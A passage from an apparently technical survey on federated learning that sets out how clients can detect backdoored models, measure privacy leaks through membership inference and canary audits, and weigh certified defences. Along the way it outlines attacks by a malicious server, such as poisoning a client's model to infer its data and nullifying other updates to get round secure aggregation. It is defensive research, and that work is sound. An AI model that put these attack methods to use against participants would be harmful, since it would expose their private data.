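One data-stealing attack produced scores of nearly 100 billion for some layers, while a clean model's highest scores stayed below 4,000 throughout training. Wang and Li do not give an overall detection rate or false positive rate in their main evaluation, so it is hard to know how well the check would work on less obvious attacks.

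A backdoor could be much harder to detect this way, because an attacker can plant one by ordinary training, without giving any layer extreme values. Wang and Li also argue that a client's own training tends to overwrite changes meant to steal data, because those changes conflict with the client's task. A backdoor conflicts less because it is designed to leave performance on that task intact. A client that did detect one would also have to stop using the model, since sitting out a round protects its data but not its predictions.

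### How good is the description?

A client that finds its model suspicious also needs to know what the backdoor does. In an experiment, the true trigger is known, so an evaluator can compare the recovered trigger with it.

The most basic measure is whether the method names the correct target class, and how many wrong classes it names too. For the trigger itself, one measure is the overlap between the recovered mask $m$ and the true mask $m^*$:

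$$O = \frac{\sum_j \min(m_j, m^*_j)}{\sum_j \max(m_j, m^*_j)}$$

An overlap of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they have no pixels in common. If the true trigger is a 16-pixel square and the recovered one covers 12 of those pixels and nothing else, the overlap is 12/16, or 0.75. This measure ignores colour, which an evaluator would have to compare separately.

Wang and colleagues compared the triggers by eye and did not calculate overlap, but they give the sizes. Dividing the smaller size by the larger gives the highest overlap possible:

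| Backdoored model | True trigger size | Recovered size | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | 0.75 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 0.92 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.79 | 0.91 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.11 | 0.30 |
| Faces, square trigger from the Trojan attack | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.09 |
| Faces, watermark trigger from the Trojan attack | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.16 |

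In the first four models, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the true one. In the last two, it looked different and appeared elsewhere in the image. All six recovered triggers still had an ASR above 97.5% and activated the same internal units of the network as the true triggers. Several patterns may activate the same backdoor, so low overlap with the true trigger does not mean that the search failed.

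A real client has no true trigger to compare against, so its most useful measure is the ASR of the recovered trigger. But the search adjusts the patch until it works on nearly all the search images, and a large enough patch can do this even for a class with no backdoor. A high ASR on those images is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. The client should measure the ASR on images it did not use in the search, separately for each source class, and repeat the test on a model it trusts. A small patch that works on the suspect model but fails on the trusted one is much stronger evidence.

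### What can a small client run?

Almost any device, including a phone, can compare fingerprints, provided that the clients have a trusted way to exchange them. BaFFLe's test needs more storage and data. A history of 20 models of about 10 MB each takes up about 200 MB, although Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 MB. A client with only a few examples of each class may not be able to tell a real change in its error rates from chance.

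CrowdGuard is better suited to hospitals or banks than to phones. In the main experiments, each client had 2,560 images, and checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds inside a trusted execution environment on a server. The client must also support such an environment, which many phones do not make available to ordinary developers.

The time needed to search for a trigger depends mostly on the number of classes. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per class for the face model with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the most suspicious ones reduced this to 1.3 hours. At 14.6 seconds per search, ten classes would take about two and a half minutes, and 90 pairs of classes about 22 minutes. Larger face models could take up to 17 days if no searches were stopped early.

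A small client may have enough computing power to run Neural Cleanse but too little data. Wang and colleagues used whole training sets, such as 35,288 images of traffic signs, although they found that the method worked similarly with test data. In the digit experiment by Sun and colleagues, each person had only about ten images of each digit. A patch that works on ten images may exploit peculiarities of those images and fail on others. Neural Cleanse was also designed for images, so a bank would need a version that changes entries on a form, using only values that each entry can take.

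A client that finds a possible trigger can ask other clients to test it on their copies of the model. If the trigger works on Bank B's model but not on Bank A's or Bank C's when all three use the same inputs, the difference comes from the models. The banks can then use the recovered trigger to estimate the ASR gap, even without knowing the original trigger.

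## How are a participant's privacy and security assessed together?

A server may send one client an altered model to corrupt the client's predictions or to find out what is in its data. The attack success rate (ASR) measures only the first harm. To assess one client fully, an evaluator also has to measure how much an attacker can learn about it and check whether a defence against one harm makes the other worse.

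Most research treats privacy and security separately. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, count only one of 16 surveys as trying to cover both, although their table lists several as covering attacks and defences for both.

### What can an attacker learn about one client?

The usual privacy test is membership inference, which decides whether a given record was in a client's training data. Many papers report its accuracy, but accuracy can hide serious leaks. For example, two attacks might be tested on 1,000 records that a hospital trained on and 1,000 that it did not. The first does slightly better than guessing on every record and correctly classifies 55% of each group. The second identifies 100 of the hospital's records without error and labels all the others non-members. Both are 55% accurate, but only the second reveals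 with certainty that particular records were in the training data.

A better measure is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The evaluator sets the attack's threshold so that it wrongly labels, say, 1% of non-members as members, then reports the share of members the attack correctly identifies. The second attack would identify at least 10% of members at that threshold, while the first might identify little more than 1%.

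Measuring an attack's success at a low false positive rate takes many records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack from a contest that NIST ran in 2025. Four clients had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacking server, helped by one client, had to work out which of 73 records belonged to which client. Even if all 73 were non-members, one false positive would give a rate of 1.4%, so a result at a 1% rate would require no false positives.

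The contest also showed that a measured leak depends on the attack. A well-known attack that relies on one signal failed against noise corresponding to an ε of 200, but de Carvalho Bertoli's combination of seven attack models and the target model's error still detected members. An ε of 200 guarantees almost nothing, since it allows one record to multiply a result's probability by about 10<sup>87</sup>. The guarantee also covers only single records, so it is weaker than a client-level guarantee with the same ε.

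A defence against poisoning does not necessarily hide which records were used for training. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), an attack that poisons training to identify those records was 89.7% accurate on hospital data when the server used plain averaging. When the server took the median of the updates instead, the attack was 91.3% accurate with IID data and 93.0% accurate with non-IID data.

Attackers can also try to reconstruct the data. They guess a set of training examples, calculate the update those examples would produce, and adjust the guess until it matches the client's real update. For images, a common measure of the result is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

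$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every pixel is off by 0.1, the PSNR is 20 decibels, and if every pixel is off by 0.01, it is 40. The evaluator should compare this with the score for a typical image of the same class, which an attacker could guess without seeing any update. For text, the share of sentences recovered is easier to interpret. In both cases the best reconstruction matters as well as the mean, because one recognisable patient is a serious leak even if the other images are blurred.

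If clients upload anonymously, privacy can also be measured by how often an attacker links an upload to the right client. Random guessing is right 20% of the time with five equally likely clients and 0.1% with 1,000, so the same accuracy indicates a much stronger attack in a large network. For an attack that only judges whether two uploads come from the same client, as in *Sniper Backdoor*, the baseline is instead 50% if half of the pairs match.

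### Checking epsilon with an audit

These measures describe particular attacks. Client-level differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has invented, but only if the software adds the right noise in the right place. An audit tests this by attacking the system. If an attack detects a client's participation with a given false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), then ε must be at least

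$$\hat\epsilon = \max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

If δ is negligible, an attack that detects the client 40% of the time with a false positive rate of 5% implies that ε is at least ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. A system that allows this attack therefore does not meet a claimed ε of 1.

*CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) applies this idea to federated learning with a canary, a training example designed to be easy to detect. It optimises the canary until its update is nearly at right angles to the other clients' updates. If the other updates add up to (0, 3) and the canary's is (1, 0), the dot product of the total and the canary's update is 1 with the canary and 0 without it. Privacy noise makes the two results harder to tell apart. The auditor inserts the canary in about half of the trial rounds,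 counts how often the attack is wrong about whether it was present, and converts the count to an ε. On photos of celebrities, a model with a formal ε of 50 had a measured ε of about 6.

In large models the canary needs no optimisation, because two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) therefore added canary clients that send random updates, which let them audit the system without extra training runs. They trained a model with 4.1 million parameters to predict the next word in posts from 341,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. The 1,000 canary clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. After training, they measured the cosine similarity between each canary's update and the model. For an unused canary this is typically within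 about 0.0005 of zero, so larger values show that the model retains traces of the canaries.

| Formal ε | Estimate, attacker sees every round | 95% lower bound | Estimate, attacker sees only the final model | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

At a formal ε of 30, the estimated ε was 2.69 for an attacker who watched every round and 0.57 for one who saw only the finished model. The second figure does not apply if the attacker is the server, which sees every round. One estimate, 382, is above the formal limit of 300, so these estimates are not strict lower bounds. With 1,000 canaries, the lower-bound method cannot give an ε above 6.24, however much the system leaks.

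The estimates describe canaries as a group, not any real client. They rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times instead of once, so a client that the server picks often may lose more privacy than estimated. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) similarly criticizes formal accounting, arguing that without a separate record for each client, it can overestimate or underestimate a client's privacy loss when clients take part at different times.

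A more recent audit, *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026), compared ordinary clients with extreme ones. It tested a method in which a server sends every client the same 8,192 candidate texts, clients vote for those most like their own data, and the server sees only noisy totals. The auditors replaced 64 candidates with texts chosen to attract a known client's votes. The method's formal ε was 1.695. The highest lower bounds on ε were 0.56 and 0.68 for clients with real reviews or tweets, and 1.11 and 1.09 for invented clients whose data were random strings. A client with very unusual data may therefore be more exposed than most, although random strings are more extreme than anything a real person would write.

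A low audit result may only mean that the attack was weak. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited non-federated training on CIFAR-10 with a formal ε of 8. Their method gave a lower bound of 6.7, compared with about 3.3 and 4.7 for two earlier methods. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also notes that, in many settings, audits of the standard private training method come within 30% of the formal limit. Audit results can also depend on chance. In *Detectability without Interference* (2026), the bounds from single-run audits varied widely between runs.

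Audits can also overestimate ε. Many auditors try several thresholds for the attack and report the one with the highest ε, which favors results that are high by chance. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated earlier audits and found that this practice made the audits' estimates exceed the formal limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. Maddock and colleagues chose their threshold this way, so their measured ε may be too high for the attack they used. Aketi and colleagues set theirs using separate data and corrected for testing five canaries.

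### Tampering with a model in order to spy

All the federated audits above assume that the server follows the protocol. In *CMI*, Zheng and Li assume instead that the server sends a poisoned model to one client. To find out which of a set of records the client trained on, the server first trains the model to give those records wrong labels. The client's training then corrects the labels of the records the client holds, but leaves most of the others wrong. For example, if the server trained the model to label a photo of a cat as a dog, and the client returns a model that labels it as a cat, the client probably has that photo.

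The experiments had 100 clients and 100 rounds. The server picked the target in 16 rounds, more than the average of ten per client but not enough to be obvious. It tested 200 records, half of them the target's. The next table gives the attack's mean accuracy over three runs. This version of the attack sorts the records into two groups without examples of known members. The defence is DP-SGD, in which the client caps each record's effect on training and adds noise.

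| Data | No poisoning | Poisoning | Poisoning, DP-SGD | Poisoning, DP-SGD, non-IID | Global model's accuracy, IID: without / with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping) | 96.3% | 99.8% | 68.8% | 80.2% | 85.2% / 46.8% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 83.0% | 86.3% | 63.8% | 71.3% | 55.7% / 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.0% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 75.0% | 88.2% / 36.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.8% | 99.5% | 56.7% | 72.7% | 59.1% / 4.3% |

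The noise protected clients with IID data, but made the model much less useful. Zheng and Li allowed an ε of 5 or 10 in each round, so the total over 16 rounds could be far higher. With an ε of 1, the attack was no better than guessing, but the global model's accuracy was at most 16.6% on any data set.

The non-IID results may overstate the privacy loss. In those experiments, the client had data from only half of the classes, while the non-members came from all of them. A server that called every record from the client's classes a member would be right about all 100 members and about 50 of the 100 non-members, giving it 75% accuracy, the same as the attack's on CIFAR-10. This rule reveals which classes the client holds, which may itself be sensitive, but it cannot distinguish members from non-members within a class. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would find only 10% of members. Zheng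 and Li report only accuracy, so their results do not show how much the attack revealed beyond the client's classes.

Secure aggregation should prevent the server from seeing the target's model, but Zheng and Li point out that a server can fill a round with fake clients and only one real client. Because the server knows the fake clients' updates and masks, it can work out the real client's update.

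*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* describes a way to do this without fake clients, by nullifying the other clients' updates. Because those updates are zero, the attack recovers the target's update exactly, however many other clients there are. In the opening example of three banks, the sum would be −0.06, Bank B's weighted update, and the server could then try to reconstruct Bank B's data from it.

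A second attack in that paper changes much less. The server alters the target's model so that a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, receive a non-zero update only when the training data have a chosen property. Other participants' models produce zero updates for those parameters and otherwise train normally. This resembles a backdoor because the model has a hidden response to a chosen feature, but the response appears in the update rather than in a prediction. An ASR test measures only predictions, so it would not be designed to find this response.

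Comparing fingerprints of the models that clients receive would expose both of these attacks and *Sniper Backdoor*. It would not expose a round full of fake clients, because the real client can receive the same model as everyone else.

### Inspecting updates without seeing them

Protecting clients from the server makes it harder to protect them from one another, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates that detectors inspect. Several methods try to let the server check whether each update is malicious without revealing its contents.

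| Method | What it reveals about one client | Main cost | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted computation | Whether the update passed the test | Much more computation and communication | Any backdoor that the same test would miss on visible updates |
| Trusted hardware | Only what the approved program releases | Special processors and trust in their maker | Flaws in the hardware, as well as backdoors the test misses |
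| Proof of a norm bound | That the update is no longer than a limit | The client must prove it for every update, and the work grows with the model | Backdoors in updates of ordinary length |
| Private replay of sampled work | Whether a sampled client's update matches its computation | Repeating part of the training under encryption | Updates outside the sample |

Encrypted computation can in principle run any detector. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* describes even the best implementations of general encrypted training as highly inefficient, so designers have a reason to encrypt only a simple test. The test's result can also leak information. Detectors often flag honest clients with unusual data, so the server may learn from a failed test that a bank's customers differ from those of other participants.

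With trusted hardware, an isolated program can do the inspection using ordinary calculations. Maddock and colleagues assume that this program sums the updates, adds privacy noise and gives the server only the noisy total. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) combines such hardware with checks by the clients. It proves that, apart from a small extra chance of failure, the server's view remains differentially private whatever the server does.

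A norm-bound proof reveals the least about the update. The client proves cryptographically that the update's length is below a limit, without disclosing its exact length or direction. The proof only enforces this limit, so it cannot stop more backdoors than ordinary clipping at the same limit. In BackFed's tests, clipping weakened the fixed-patch backdoor only slightly.

*OPFL* (2026) uses replay, repeating sampled clients' work under encryption and accepting small differences because two computers rarely produce exactly the same numbers. In its experiments, it caught the attacks tested and rejected few honest clients. Sampling reduces the computation but can let attackers escape. If the system checked 5% of updates at random, a client that attacked in one round would escape 95% of the time, and one that attacked in ten would escape about 60% of the time. Replay also seems poorly suited to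 catching a client that puts triggers in its own data and then trains exactly as instructed, because repeating the work would produce the same update.

### Why a private report cannot reliably reveal one victim

Clients could instead test their own models and report whether they are affected. A client such as a bank may not want others to know that it is a victim, so the server might publish the number of victims with client-level differential privacy, which limits what the number reveals about any one client.

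Take any test that reads the report and decides whether Bank B is a victim, and let $O$ be all the reports that lead it to answer yes. In a count, a client that is not a victim adds nothing, so changing Bank B's answer from yes to no has the same effect as removing the bank. The definition of differential privacy therefore gives

$$\Pr[O \mid \text{B is a victim}] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[O \mid \text{B is not a victim}] + \delta$$

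Ignoring δ, if ε is 1 and the test wrongly answers yes 5% of the time, it can correctly answer yes at most e × 5%, or about 13.6%, of the time, however it analyzes the report.

A standard way to publish such a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which for ε = 1 has a scale of 1. If there are no victims, the noisy count exceeds 2.30 only 5% of the time. Raising an alarm above that value gives these detection rates:

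| Number of victims | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 3 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 96.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% |

A private report can therefore reveal an attack on ten clients almost every time, but will usually miss an attack on one. These rates hold only if clients never make mistakes. If 1,000 clients each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the count would be around ten even without an attack, and would vary by about three. An attack on one client would then be even harder to detect, and an attack on ten would be missed about one time in ten.

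Weaker privacy makes a single victim easier to detect. Detecting one 90% of the time with a 5% false positive rate requires an ε of at least ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Repeating the report also helps detection, but each repetition weakens privacy further, and 20 reports at ε = 1 can add up to an ε of 20.

Secure aggregation without noise would give the exact number of victims and hide their names. One victim among 1,000 clients would be visible in the count, but anyone who knew the other 999 answers could work out the last. A malicious server could also publish a false count. A check for a single victim therefore has to run on the client, which can see its own test result without noise and without asking the server. The client can then decide whether to tell anyone.

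### Differential privacy as protection against a backdoor

The same guarantee that hides an honest client also limits what a malicious one can do. If the presence of one client barely changes the probability of any result, it barely changes the probability that the model contains a working backdoor. For $k$ malicious clients that join the training, applying the definition $k$ times gives

$$\mathrm{E}[a_i] \le e^{k\epsilon}\, b_i$$

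where $\mathrm{E}[a_i]$ is client $i$'s expected ASR over the randomness of training and $b_i$ is its expected ASR without the attackers. The formula omits δ, whose effect also grows with $k$. Unlike most results in this field, the limit applies to each client separately, so an attacker cannot get round it by concentrating on one victim. With a clean baseline of 1%, it gives these maximum expected ASRs:

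| Malicious clients | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 12.2% | No limit |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of attackers grows, and practical values of ε are often much larger than those in the table. In the Stack Overflow experiment by Andrew and colleagues, noise with a formal ε of about 29 already reduced word-prediction accuracy from 25.3% to 20.6%. At that ε, the formula guarantees no protection against even one malicious client. Noise may still weaken a backdoor in practice, but it did not reliably stop CollaPois.

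An audit cannot strengthen the guarantee, because the formula requires an ε that covers everything a malicious client might do. The measured ε of 0.57 describes only one attack on privacy, so it cannot replace the value of 29.

If clients add the noise themselves, as in the recommender that Arazzi and colleagues attacked, a malicious client can leave it out. A guarantee that covers only single records, such as the one DP-SGD gives a client, does not limit a client that poisons all its records.

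### Certified accuracy

A certified defence guarantees a correct prediction on particular inputs as long as no more than a stated number of clients are malicious. One such method, FLCert, divides the clients into groups at random, trains a separate model for each group and decides each prediction by a vote across the models. Because the groups are trained separately, a malicious client can corrupt only its own group's vote.

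If 15 of 20 models vote for the right class and four for the runner-up, the margin is 11. Each malicious client can at worst take one vote from the right class and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. Five malicious clients would leave the right class ahead by ten votes to nine, but six could change the result. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose margin is large enough:

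$$\mathrm{CA}(m) = \frac{\#\{x \in D : \Delta(x) \ge 2m\}}{|D|}$$

where $m$ is the number of malicious clients, $D$ is the test set and $\Delta(x)$ is the margin for input $x$, reduced by one if the right class would lose a tie.

Random groups of clients can lack some classes if the clients' data differ. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura et al., 2026) therefore puts clients with different kinds of data in each group. The experiments used 100 clients, each with only two of the ten MNIST digits. With 50 training images per client and no attackers, certified accuracy was about 90% for both CARVY-FL and FLCert. It stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients under CARVY-FL and up to two under FLCert. For a single global model, it fell to almost zero with one malicious client.

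The guarantee must weaken as attackers are added, because each one reduces the vote margin by two. CARVY-FL's certified accuracy was above 60% with nine malicious clients but below 20% with ten. Ten attackers in separate groups control half of the 20 models, so a prediction could hold only if the vote was unanimous. In tests with a real backdoor, CARVY-FL's ASR on MNIST was about 50% lower than FLCert's with eight malicious clients, but sometimes higher with ten or eleven malicious clients.

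Certified accuracy is also an average, which Nakada and colleagues calculated on a test set with equal numbers of every digit. A figure of 90% could mean that each client has a guarantee for 90% of its inputs, or that nine clients in ten have a guarantee for all their inputs and the tenth has none. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by calculating certified accuracy separately on each client's test data. That data should include triggered inputs, because a guarantee for an ordinary 7 may not cover the same 7 with a patch on it.

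The defence reduces privacy. To form its groups, CARVY-FL requires every client's update from an initial round of training, and secure aggregation would hide those updates. FLCert doesn't require access to individual updates, but splitting 100 clients into 20 groups means secure aggregation hides each update among about five instead of 100.

Nakada and colleagues also assume that the server is honest, and the limit from differential privacy depends on whoever adds the noise doing so correctly. Neither guarantee covers a server that trains the model properly and then sends one client a different model. The trusted hardware that keeps a malicious server's view private limits only what the server learns, so the victim would still have to check the copy it received.
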